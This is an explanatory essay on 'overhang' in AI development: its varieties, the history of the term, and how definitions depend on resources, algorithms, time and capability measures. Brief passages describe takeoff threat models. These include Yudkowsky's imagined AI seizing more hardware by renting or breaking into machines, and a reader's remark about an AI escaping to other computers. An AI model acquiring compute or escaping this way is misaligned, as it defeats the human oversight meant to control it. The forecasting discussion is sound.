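# Overhang in AI development: what the term means, its varieties, and when it leads to a sudden jump

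## How hardware, algorithms and data together produce AI capability

In AI development, an overhang is a gap between the capability that existing resources could support and the capability in use. These resources may be computer chips, methods, data, or unused abilities of a finished AI system. Definitions vary, but they share the idea of a reserve that could be put to use faster than it could be built from scratch.

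An everyday example of overhang is a badly written program that wastes a fast computer's speed. Rewriting the program gives a much quicker answer on the same machine. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the forum GreaterWrong, gives a measured example from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms (the procedures a program follows) for a factor of about 43,000.

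A problem that took one minute to solve in 2003 would have taken about 82 years in 1988. If the gains from hardware and algorithms simply multiply, the 2003 computer would have needed a month with the 1988 algorithms, and the 1988 computer would have needed about 17 hours with the 2003 algorithms. The difference between 82 years and 17 hours on the same 1988 computer is an overhang, though nobody in 1988 could have known its size.

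### Compute, training and inference

Programmers write planning software by hand, but today's AI systems use neural networks, large webs of simple calculating units that learn from examples. Their capability therefore depends on data as well as hardware and algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, treats compute, algorithms and data as the three drivers of progress in the most advanced AI.

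Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A chip performing a million billion operations every second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. Developers therefore spread the work over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and it still takes weeks or months.

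A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models that handle images, sound or video encode those as tokens too. During training, the model predicts the next token in a piece of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, to reduce the error. After trillions of such predictions, the developer has a file of weights. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a person's question, which the model generates token by token.

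Training and inference differ greatly in cost. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in late 2025, put the compute for a single frontier training run at about $500 million and cite projections of $1–10 billion for the next generation. Copying the trained model costs almost nothing because it is a file. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, lists this "lossless replication" among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. A copy includes the program and everything the system has learned, whereas each new human surgeon has to spend years learning surgery. The system's owner can also pause a copy, store it or start a thousand more.

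The chips that trained a model can also run copies of it. Suppose that training took 10^26 FLOP over 100 days and that the finished model uses 10^12 FLOP per token. In another 100 days, the same chips could produce 10^14 tokens, or a trillion a day. If each copy produces 100,000 tokens an hour, that is enough for about 400,000 copies running around the clock. These numbers are invented, and they generously assume that chips are as efficient in inference as in training. But even if the result is ten times too high, the chips could run about 40,000 copies, a workforce the size of a large company. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short entry from an AI forecasting research project, concludes that if plenty of suitable hardware exists before the software does, the arrival of one powerful system probably means the arrival of a great many.

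An owner can also use inference compute to improve a single answer. Reasoning systems, as Bengio and colleagues describe them, write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do markedly better on hard mathematics and science questions with more compute for those steps. A model's capability therefore depends partly on how much compute its user runs it with.

### What more of each input buys

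A scaling law is an observed relationship between a model's error, usually in predicting the next token, and the model's size, the amount of training data and the training compute. The error falls predictably as these grow, but with diminishing returns. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by a fifth, an error of 100 falls to 80, then to 64, then to about 51. The third increase removes about 13 points, compared with 20 for the first, and takes a hundred times as much compute.

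According to Bengio and colleagues, this regularity has held while model size grew by six orders of magnitude, and developers have based very large investments on it. They also warn that it is not mathematically guaranteed and may fail at scales nobody has tried. A fall in error also does not translate directly into usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the scaling laws implied, but the company still discontinued it.

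A larger model needs more calculation for every token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and a longer training run. In 2020, researchers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimated that they could reach the same error with 65% less compute by training a model 2.7 times larger and stopping much earlier. That would make the same chips nearly three times as effective. Other researchers corrected the recommended balance again in 2022, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts that correction among the easy gains that AI research has already used up.

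Better algorithms act much like extra chips, so researchers often combine the two into one number called effective compute. This is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to some reference year. If a developer has 10 times the chips and its algorithms need only a third as much calculation for the same result, it has 30 times the effective compute.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) was an early use of the idea. It covered the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018, when compute grew 300,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency 25-fold, for a combined growth of 7.5 million-fold. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated combined growth since 2014 at about 22 billion-fold, with a factor of around a million from physical compute and about 22,000 from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues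 estimate the current pace by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 times a year and stress that each factor is uncertain. Some estimates of the algorithmic factor are as high as 6.

The multiplication is convenient but somewhat misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a better algorithm as the factor by which a developer can cut compute and still match the old algorithm's performance, and allows this factor to change with the scale of the training run. A new method might halve the compute needed for a small model and cut it tenfold for a large one. The threefold efficiency gain, and the thirtyfold total based on it, would then be correct at only one scale. The 17-hour figure for the 1988 computer also assumes that an algorithm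 that works well on a modern machine would have helped an old one just as much.

Effective compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. Using more of it in training tends to produce a more capable model, but using more of it in inference may only produce more of the work that the model can already do. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, separates efficiency from capability in his model of automated AI research. He defines efficiency as the output per unit of inference compute on tasks that AI can perform, and capability as the share of research tasks that it can perform. Standard growth models merge the two, and he objects that they therefore imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He reasonably finds this implausible. A large reserve of chips may therefore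 allow developers to run many copies of a mediocre system, which is not equivalent to running a few copies of an excellent one.

Two more steps come between the trained network and the product that people use. In post-training, which usually takes less compute than the earlier training, developers refine the model on chosen examples or reward it for good output. They also build a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, so that a system that only produces text can search the web or run a program. Both steps can bring out abilities after the developer has paid for the most expensive stage of training. Sometimes a change of instructions is enough. Bengio and colleagues note that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

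### Takeoff and discontinuity

Much of the interest in overhangs comes from people who try to forecast how abruptly AI will advance. They call the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it "takeoff", but they do not all agree on when it starts. A reply to Stein-Perlman's *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) attributes some of the confusion to this disagreement. According to the reply, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed takeoff as something that follows artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work, whereas in the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view it begins earlier.

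A discontinuity is an advance much larger than the past trend would have produced in the same time. Forecasters often measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If effective compute has been growing tenfold a year and a new method multiplies it by 1,000 in a month, the jump equals about three years of progress. A takeoff can also be fast without a discontinuity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software, and its argument requires only that ordinary improvements speed up the research that leads to further improvements.

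The size of an overhang limits how large a jump its release could cause. If the trend is tenfold growth per year, an unused factor of 10 equals one year of progress and an unused factor of 1,000 equals three. How long the release takes matters as much. Using up the thousandfold reserve in a month produces a jump of three years' progress. Using it up evenly over three years adds another factor of 10 to each year's growth, so progress runs at twice its usual pace during that time, without a sudden jump.

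The size of the reserve matters for planning. If it is small, progress depends on building chip factories and data centres, which outsiders can watch. If it is large, capability could rise with little visible change in hardware. Forethought points out that many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware or on thresholds of training compute, which rapid progress in software would quickly make obsolete.

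Forecasts of a runaway acceleration are also very sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulation runs, AI progress became self-sustaining with chips and human researchers held fixed. The share was zero among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the actual rate of improvement differ by a factor of about ten. His figures concern how fast researchers find better methods rather than how many are left to find, but the number left is unlikely to be easier to estimate.

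### Six varieties of overhang

Overhangs differ in what is unused and what would bring it into use. The table lists six varieties, but one event can release several at once. For example, a new training method that suits ordinary chips would draw on both an algorithmic and a hardware overhang.

| Variety | Unused resource | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Chips that exist, or that a developer could quickly get, and that could support much more AI capability than they do | Software able to use them, or a decision to buy them or divert them to AI |
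| Algorithmic overhang | Better methods, undiscovered or known but unused | Discovery or adoption of the method |
| Inference overhang | Computation available for running a trained model, beyond what its users spend | Running more copies, or letting each work longer on a problem |
| Data overhang | Useful data, such as video or private records, that models have not learned from | Access to the data, or methods that learn from them well |
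| Elicitation overhang | Abilities that a trained model has but does not show | Better prompts, a better harness or cheap further training |
| Deployment overhang | Abilities of existing systems that people and organisations leave unused | Adoption: new habits, reorganised work, regulatory approval |

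## Where the term came from and how its meaning shifted

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "hardware overhang" in his essay "Hard Takeoff", published on 2 December 2008. He was listing reasons to expect a hard takeoff, an advance in AI so fast that people have little or no time to react. He did not define the phrase, so he may have expected readers to know it already, and earlier uses may exist.

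The most obvious gap in the essay is between the computers an AI starts on and those it could soon reach. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a successful AI spreading to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes by renting machines or breaking into them. He also described "a subtler sort of hardware overhang" in the speed of single processors. A 2008 processor took about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, so the processor is some 20 million times faster at work that must be done one step at a time.

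Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's billions of neurons, working in parallel, mostly make up for this slowness by looking up stored results. A well-designed program on a mid-sized cluster could then think much faster than a person, even if the cluster had less total computing power than a brain. Nobody could write that program, because hardware "has run so far ahead of AI theory". He expected a sudden jump in AI capability when somebody found the right theory.

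He also mentioned another gap in a single sentence, saying that people do not make efficient use of the experimental data they have already gathered. The modern sense of "data overhang" is only loosely related to his example.

The argument about serial speed fits the later history of AI rather poorly. One reader of the essay objected that the brain's parallelism is real and resembles that of a graphics chip. Developers later built AI on graphics chips, which perform thousands of calculations at once. Another reader expected the program itself to be small and the "mind" to consist mostly of learned coefficients and connections, which fairly describes a modern neural network. This affects how quickly anyone can release an overhang. A programmer can install a better planning algorithm in an afternoon, but a developer who finds a better way to train large networks may need weeks or months for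 a new training run.

### Late software and plentiful hardware

Yudkowsky assumed that hardware was ahead of software. Two years later, in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would follow if it stayed ahead for a long time. They started from an argument by several well-known AI researchers that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060, because cheap processors would exceed the power of the human brain within a few decades and the necessary software would follow within about two more.

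The weak step in the argument is the one from hardware to software. The day after the two gave their talk, Sandberg (2010) noted in *Why early singularities are softer* that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought larger jumps. Sandberg explained this by arguing that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that take time to produce results, so ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand people working for ten.

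If the software is fairly easy to develop, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as some project can afford a machine just large enough to run it. That project will have little computing power left for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If the software is hard to develop, chips will keep improving for years after they are good enough. By the time the last insight arrives, the same budget will pay for many copies, or for a faster or larger version. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". For example, if computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the software arrives 20 years after the hardware is good enough, a budget that would once have paid for one copy will pay for about a thousand.

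He concluded that an early "singularity", meaning runaway improvement of AI by AI, would begin gradually, while a late one would be sharp. He found it hard to make a coherent argument for a late and smooth one.

The argument for a gradual early start assumes that running the first AI takes up the whole machine. But with neural networks, even a project at the limit of its budget could run thousands of copies on the chips that trained the first system. If AI arrives early, there will be fewer chips in the world, but the first developer may still have some to spare.

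Sandberg also considered how to respond to a late, sharp singularity. Researchers could try to remove the software bottleneck now, though he supposed that anyone who could easily do so would have done it already. Institutions could prepare for a breakthrough that almost nobody expected, or even slow the improvement of chips, but he doubted that anyone would want to. He suggested speeding up brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned human brain on a computer, because its progress might depend more on hardware and less on insight. But if the neuroscience came late, emulations would have the same overhang.

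### The overhang as a population of copies

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described how digital minds could multiply until they filled the available hardware. In their account, this would require no further discovery after the first such mind, because copying software costs so little.

The phrase had reached technology blogs by January 2014, when 33rd Square published *Could a Hardware Overhang Lead To An Intelligence Explosion?*, about whether loading an AGI onto a future supercomputer would be too dangerous. Later that year, Nick Bostrom used it in his book *Superintelligence* to discuss whether takeoff would be slow or fast. He reasoned that if human-level software arrives late, there may already be enough computing power to run many copies at high speed. He also wrote of a "content overhang", the stock of existing human writing that a machine could quickly absorb.

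AI Impacts turned this usage into a definition in July 2018. There is a hardware overhang if enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. The hardware's owners would then only have to divert it to AI. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful system is very expensive and such systems stay rare for a while. In this definition, the unused resource is hardware that has already been built, and it can be used for powerful AI once the software is finished.

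In the rare case where the first AI system uses all of its machine's capacity, an overhang could still appear soon afterward. One forum writer pointed out that the developers would have a strong incentive to make the system run faster on less hardware. Such work has sometimes delivered thousandfold gains, and even a tenfold gain would let the same machine run ten copies.

The wiki entry on GreaterWrong defines "computing overhang" as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. It lists an intelligence explosion and many copies of an AGI as consequences. Under this definition, there can be an overhang even if the chips have been busy for years running inefficient programs.

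### From copies to training runs

Until 2018 these accounts were mostly about what would happen once human-level software existed. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (July 2020), the machine learning researcher Jones applied the word to the years before such software existed. OpenAI had recently released GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. Jones defined an overhang as a situation where people have long been able to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the whole economy, but haven't because nobody has realised it is possible.

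In Jones's account, the unused resource was mostly money. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so a model a hundred times larger, at $1 billion or more, would take about 1% of that. Companies could build one without new theory once their executives started treating language models as a business, which Jones thought might happen within months.

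A reader of the post suggested why Google, whose researchers had invented the type of network behind GPT-3, had not already built something larger. The reader thought Google's own AI group was too practical to gamble on scale, while its sister company DeepMind believed that researchers would have to invent the parts of a general intelligence one at a time. If so, the money was sitting unused because of a mistaken belief. Two years later, the same reader reported that both groups had moved strongly towards building larger models.

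The hundredfold increase took years rather than months. Jones's figures imply that training GPT-3 took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 200 times as much. One likely reason for the delay, which Jones had mentioned, was the supply of chips. He estimated that the chips for GPT-3 amounted to about 1% of what Nvidia, the main supplier, sold to data centres in a quarter. A project a hundred times larger would have needed a whole quarter's sales, so the chips were not available at once, even though the money was.

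Discussion of overhangs seems to have grown after this. All 19 posts that GreaterWrong lists under "computing overhang" date from June 2020 or later, and six are from 2023. The list is only a rough guide, since users choose which posts to label and may have left older ones unlabeled.

### Altman's argument for short timelines

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the term in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023. Altman (2023) distinguished short from long timelines to AGI and slow from fast takeoffs, and wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. Shorter timelines seemed to him to make coordination easier and a slower takeoff more likely, "due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

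Like Sandberg, Altman reasoned that if AI arrives early, fewer spare chips will be available and it will advance more gradually. But Sandberg was writing about a breakthrough whose date nobody could choose, while Altman ran a company that could try to bring the date forward, so the argument became a reason to hurry.

Altman did not say what he was comparing short timelines with, and his readers disagreed. One thought he meant a pause in which AI developers stopped for ten years while chip makers carried on, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Genewein and colleagues use a growth rate of 1.5 times a year for hardware per dollar, which comes to a factor of about 58 over ten years. At that rate, a system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 170 equally priced ones after the pause, which is a small cluster. Running it on a laptop would also require algorithms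 to improve a great deal during the pause.

Another reader was puzzled because developers in 2023 could still greatly increase their use of compute. If AGI arrived soon, most of that room would still be unused, so the overhang would be large. This reader used "overhang" to mean the possibility of reaching transformative AI before developers have scaled up as far as they can, either with something close to current methods or after an important discovery.

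The same reader suggested that Altman might instead have meant the gap between the compute needed to build the first AGI and the much smaller amount that better designs would need. AI systems could close this gap quickly by improving their own algorithms. The reader thought it obvious that shorter timelines would make this gap smaller. They seem at least as likely to make it larger, because an AGI built early would probably use cruder methods and leave more to improve.

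Much of the disagreement comes from the word "later". A ten-year timeline could mean ten years of steady AI development or a ten-year pause followed by a quick sprint. With steady development, developers use new chips as they appear, while during a pause the unused potential accumulates. Altman's claim is a plausible argument against a long pause, at least if nobody slows chip production too, but a much weaker argument for going faster than a steady pace. Five days after Altman's post, Zach Stein-Perlman proposed that people stop using the phrase "compute overhang" and say what they mean.

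In February 2024, Lovely's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* objected to Altman's plans for chip manufacturing, because more chips mean more available compute, which he had said would make takeoff faster. Some readers of the original post had already wondered whether he had decided what he wanted to do first and found the reason afterward. His motives don't affect whether the argument is correct, and new chips don't add to the unused stock if developers put them straight into training. The objection still has some force, because those chips could later run copies of the models they had trained.

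### Capability overhang

While this dispute was about chips, other people were using the word for undiscovered abilities in the models themselves. In late 2022 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that current models were "far more capable than we think" and that the techniques for exploring them were immature. He asked what capabilities remained unknown because nobody had thought to test for them. The unused resource here was an ability that a developer had already paid to create, and a good test or a lucky question might be enough to reveal it.

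Clark had helped to set out the basis for this worry in February 2022, as a co-author of a paper from Anthropic. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can predict a large model's overall performance quite well, but not its specific abilities. Developers who don't know in advance what a model will be able to do are likely to miss some of its abilities when they release it.

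By December 2022 the phrase "capability overhang" had reached the general press, and its meaning was already shifting. A technology journalist, writing soon after the launch of ChatGPT, defined it as skills hidden in AI systems that researchers had not begun to investigate. But his main example was a friend with no formal training in programming who had used ChatGPT to write an Excel macro. Researchers already knew that language models could write code, and OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT was new in letting anybody use such a model by talking to it. The example therefore illustrated a known skill that most people had not been able to use, which did not fit the journalist's definition.

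Clark kept to the narrower meaning. In March 2023 the programmer Willison (2023) quoted him as saying that GPT-4, like GPT-3 before it, had a capability overhang. He said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, and that people would discover it together over the coming years. He meant the phrase partly as a warning, adding that nobody therefore knew the full range of possible misuses either.

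OpenAI adopted the phrase in January 2026 with a more optimistic meaning. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), an OpenAI report from the same month, instead compares what AI tools can do with how typical users use them. These measures differ because a firm may use a system heavily but gain little from it until it reorganises its work. Under both definitions, adoption would close the gap, whereas Clark expected discovery to do so.

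The new meaning also suits OpenAI's business, because people mostly close the gap by using more of what the company sells. Simo's *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* presented a plan for OpenAI to "address capability overhang" through better products. In 2023 Altman had described a compute overhang as a danger that faster progress could reduce, but by 2026 his company was using "overhang" to mean an opportunity that its customers had not yet taken.

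Some of the older senses survive. People discussing inference still worry about large numbers of copies, though they no longer have to assume that the software is decades late. Jones's sense, that much better AI is already within reach, also remains in use. A December 2025 post that links to *Are we in an AI overhang?* is titled "Are We In A Coding Overhang?" Yudkowsky's gap in serial speed and his example of neglected experimental data have mostly faded as separate categories. Sandberg's picture, in which the hardware is ready and only one final insight is missing, is also much less convincing now that developers spend billions of dollars scaling up methods they already have.

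## What an exact definition of overhang must fix

Before Zach Stein-Perlman published *Taboo “compute overhang”* in March 2023, he asked some friends what "hardware overhang" means, and they gave different answers. The most common was that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI, which he thought was a useless concept. He had also seen researchers use several definitions, so he expected many people to misunderstand anyone who used the phrase without explaining it.

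He considered declaring one definition the standard, though he still preferred that people avoid the term. His best candidate defined compute overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

Stein-Perlman's definition differs considerably from AI Impacts' 2018 definition, which concerns how many powerful systems existing hardware could run. Suppose a developer trains a very powerful model on every chip it can get. It has no overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense, because it cannot quickly train anything larger. But it may have a very large overhang in AI Impacts' sense, because the same chips can start running copies of the model on the day training ends.

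### The replies to Stein-Perlman

One commenter agreed that the phrase causes confusion and listed seven things they used it to mean. Four are gaps: running an advanced system takes far less compute than building it, developers could soon make a capable system run on less compute, researchers may have missed easy discoveries, and many chips may be doing work that is worth less than AI would be. The other three are closer to consequences: a couple of hackers in a garage might make a breakthrough that people expected only from the top 100 laboratories, small groups might make progress that outsiders cannot see, and controls on compute might do little to change the course of AI. Using one term for both makes it hard to ask whether the gaps really have those consequences.

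Another commenter proposed splitting the term in two. One of the two, the "pre-AGI compute overhang", is the possibility of reaching AGI before developers have scaled up training runs as far as they quickly could, which matches what one of Altman's readers meant by "overhang". A developer needs only money and chips to reach AGI if current methods are nearly good enough, but if an important idea is still missing, it also needs a discovery that may never come. The term therefore combines a hardware overhang with an algorithmic one.

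The "post-AGI compute overhang" is the room that the first AGI has to improve its own algorithms. The commenter first described it as a gap in compute, but Stein-Perlman couldn't tell which two quantities to compare, and the commenter admitted botching the description. In the corrected version, compute stays fixed at the amount that trained the first AGI, and the gap is between the intelligence people got from that compute and the intelligence the AGI could get from it after a few rounds of improving its software.

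The size of an overhang can depend a great deal on whether it is measured in compute or in intelligence. Suppose a better design needs a hundredth of the compute for the same ability. The gap in compute is then a factor of 100, while the gap in intelligence is the extra ability the better design would have if it used as much compute as the old one. That extra ability may be modest if returns to compute diminish.

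Stein-Perlman accepted that both concepts seem useful in some contexts. But a further reply casts some doubt on the line between them. Its writer argued that researchers already have components with superhuman abilities and can use them to speed up parts of AI research long before anyone builds a complete AGI. If so, some of the improvement the commenter placed after AGI will happen before it.

In September 2023, Stein-Perlman made his own proposed definition more precise in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. He defined an overhang by how far leading laboratories could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and had permission, especially by using more training compute. He suggested measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute.

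### A definition with four parameters

These definitions differ in whose resources count, which algorithms the owner may use, how long the owner has, and how to measure capability. A general definition can leave all four open until somebody fills them in:

*overhang = C(available resources, allowed algorithms, time allowed) − C(in use now)*

Here C is capability on the chosen measure. The first term is the most that the owner of the resources could achieve with those algorithms in that time, and the second is what people are using today. The first three parameters are the baseline for the comparison.

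**Resources.** An estimate has to specify whose resources it counts, since a single laboratory has far fewer chips than the whole world. It should also specify what keeps those resources from being used. If a law limits the size of training runs, a laboratory's spare chips count towards the overhang, but they can't cause fast progress until the government repeals the law or the laboratory evades it. AI Impacts concludes that the overhang doesn't matter if the limit is stable and nobody can evade it.

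**Algorithms.** The algorithms a definition assumes can matter far more than the chips it assumes. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, describes the worry about a five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities, during which hardware keeps improving. If hardware per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, one of the growth rates given earlier, the same budget will buy about 7.6 times as much compute after the ban. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), considers a pause that stops only large training runs, so algorithms keep improving too. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year, five years of such a pause would multiply the hardware gain by 243, for a total factor of about 1,800.

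The larger figure is probably too high. AI Impacts notes that some improvements in algorithms depend on scale or only become the best choice at larger scales, so a pause in large training runs would probably slow progress in algorithms too. But even if algorithms improved much more slowly, the two overhangs would still differ greatly in size, though both follow a five-year halt and start from the same chips.

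The definition must fix how much **time** the developer has, because this limits which chips it can get and what it can do with them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) puts the wait for rented chips at about zero and the wait for a new chip factory at four to five years. A developer can usually rent hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months, which is enough for a training run of around 10^24 FLOP, about 1% of the largest runs of 2025. With only a day, it can run more copies of a model it already has, but it can't train a large new one.

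More time also lets a developer learn to use its chips well. Stein-Perlman expected a 10^28 FLOP training run to go better if the same laboratory had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier, though he didn't know how much better. He thought the truth was somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, money buys compute efficiently and capability depends on compute alone, while at the other, extra spending on a run much larger than any before it achieves almost nothing. An overhang measured in FLOP may therefore overstate what a sudden increase in compute would achieve.

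**Measure of capability.** Training compute is easy to count, but it is an input, and most people care about what the system can do. One alternative is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and note that both time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Their model could be used to estimate how much a reserve of chips would extend the time horizon, but the result depends on their assumption about how spending on compute improves algorithms.

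The number of copies is another possible measure. A reader of the September post thought that much of what people call overhang is about inference, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Someone replying on the AI Impacts blog agreed that people had used the word this way, but thought this had become less common. devrandom (2024) still used the word this way in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, keeping the 2018 definition, and argued that copies of one model would work together better than people do, because their weights are identical and an improvement to one can go to all. If so, counting copies would underestimate what a large number of them could do.

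The subtraction also needs a scale. One forum commenter counted the additional copies of a program that a machine could run, so a machine with ten times the power the program needs has an overhang of nine. Measured in orders of magnitude, the same machine has an overhang of one. For training compute, the ratio, here ten, is usually clearer.

The table puts five definitions into this form. None gives a number for the time allowed, and some also leave other parameters open.

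| Definition | Resources | Algorithms | Time | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2018 | Hardware that owners could divert to AI | Those of the first powerful system | As soon as the software exists | Number of powerful systems |
| The wiki on GreaterWrong | Existing computing power | New, more efficient ones | Not stated | Efficiency |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | What a leading laboratory could use | Not stated | "Quickly" | Mainly training compute |
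| Pre-AGI overhang | The largest attainable training run | Current ones, or ones researchers may find | "Some short timescale" | Whether the system is an AGI |
| Post-AGI overhang | The compute that trained the first AGI | Those that AI could soon find | A few rounds of improvement | Intelligence |

### An invented example with three baselines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run so far used 10^26 FLOP, and that a new run would use today's algorithms and could last up to six months. One laboratory's idle chips would allow a run 3 times as large, all of that laboratory's chips would allow one 10 times as large, and all the AI chips in the world would allow one 100 times as large.

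The overhang is therefore a factor of 3, 10 or 100, depending on the baseline. The next table converts each figure into other units. The third column assumes that the largest run normally grows 3.75-fold a year, the product of the earlier rates of 1.5 for hardware per dollar and 2.5 for spending. The last two columns assume that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the model's error by a fifth and quadruples the length of the tasks it can complete.

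| Resources counted | Overhang in training compute | Equivalent growth at the usual rate | Error, starting from 100 | Task length, starting from 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's idle chips | 3 times | 10 months | 90 | 1.9 hours |
| All the laboratory's chips | 10 times | 21 months | 80 | 4 hours |
| All AI chips in the world | 100 times | 3.5 years | 64 | 16 hours |

Two people could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about whether the overhang is large. One might be thinking of the laboratory's idle chips and the other of the world's. Or they might use the same row but different columns, with one citing a hundredfold increase in compute and the other a fall in error from 100 to 64, which sounds less dramatic. The size of the overhang also depends on the time allowed. In three months instead of six, the same chips could do half as much calculation, so the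 laboratory's tenfold overhang would fall to fivefold.

The best baseline depends on the question. For a forecast of the laboratory's next model, the idle chips are probably the most relevant. For the risk of a sudden sprint, all the laboratory's chips are relevant, because its managers could decide to use them. The hundredfold figure is a poor guide to the next training run, since no developer controls the world's chips or could easily combine them.

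Stein-Perlman went further and said that the global supply of hardware is not the relevant quantity for forecasts or decisions. This is reasonable for training, but less convincing for running copies of a trained model, which don't need to share one data centre. A reader of his September post made the related point that a limit on training runs would not limit the chips available to an AI that escapes to other computers.

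### Cases that strain the definition

Stein-Perlman dismissed his friends' most common answer because, with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train human-level AI. If the formula allows every possible algorithm, the overhang is therefore always huge, whether the owner has a laptop or a thousand data centres, and a forecaster can learn nothing about the hardware from its size. The obvious fix is to include only algorithms that the owner already has or could find in the time allowed.

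But nobody knows which algorithms researchers could find. A commenter answered that we should therefore use probabilities. They thought it was important to have a name for the possibility that the world is one or a few easily found insights away from building AGI with much less compute than the largest training runs so far. They accepted that the concept would stay fuzzy, because even someone who understood every possible AGI design would not know how long researchers would take to discover the good ones.

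As a second invented example, suppose that over the next two years there is a 60% chance that researchers find nothing important, a 30% chance that they make algorithms ten times more efficient and a 10% chance that they make them a thousand times more efficient. The most likely outcome is no overhang. The average gain is a factor of about 104, nearly all of it from the least likely outcome, while averaging the orders of magnitude gives a factor of only about four. A single number would therefore be misleading, so a forecaster should give each outcome and its probability.

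Such probabilities are largely guesswork, but leaving undiscovered methods out of a forecast amounts to giving them a probability of zero, which is probably a worse guess. The commenter's reply seems right, and it is compatible with Stein-Perlman's objection to the unrestricted version.

An exact definition must also fix whether resources already in profitable use count. In April 2026, Albergotti reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that the leading laboratories he spoke to worried they had not spent enough on compute. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), rental prices for four-year-old Nvidia H100 chips had been falling but had recently begun to soar, because there was enough demand to use every available chip, old or new. There may be almost no hardware overhang left if only idle chips count, but there may still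 be a large one if every chip that its owner could divert counts.

Even a laboratory with no idle chips could put more compute into its final training run. According to felipecalerof's estimate, that run uses only about 10% of research and development compute. The laboratory could in principle make the run about ten times larger by cancelling everything else, but it would lose the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Taking chips away from customers would also reduce its revenue. An estimate of overhang can reasonably count these chips as available if it includes the losses from diverting them.

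Some overhangs become visible only in hindsight, like those that later planning software and chess programs revealed on old machines. Identifying them means considering algorithms that did not exist at the time. The result may be correct about the old hardware, but nobody could have acted on it then, so this differs from claiming that people had a better method and ignored it.

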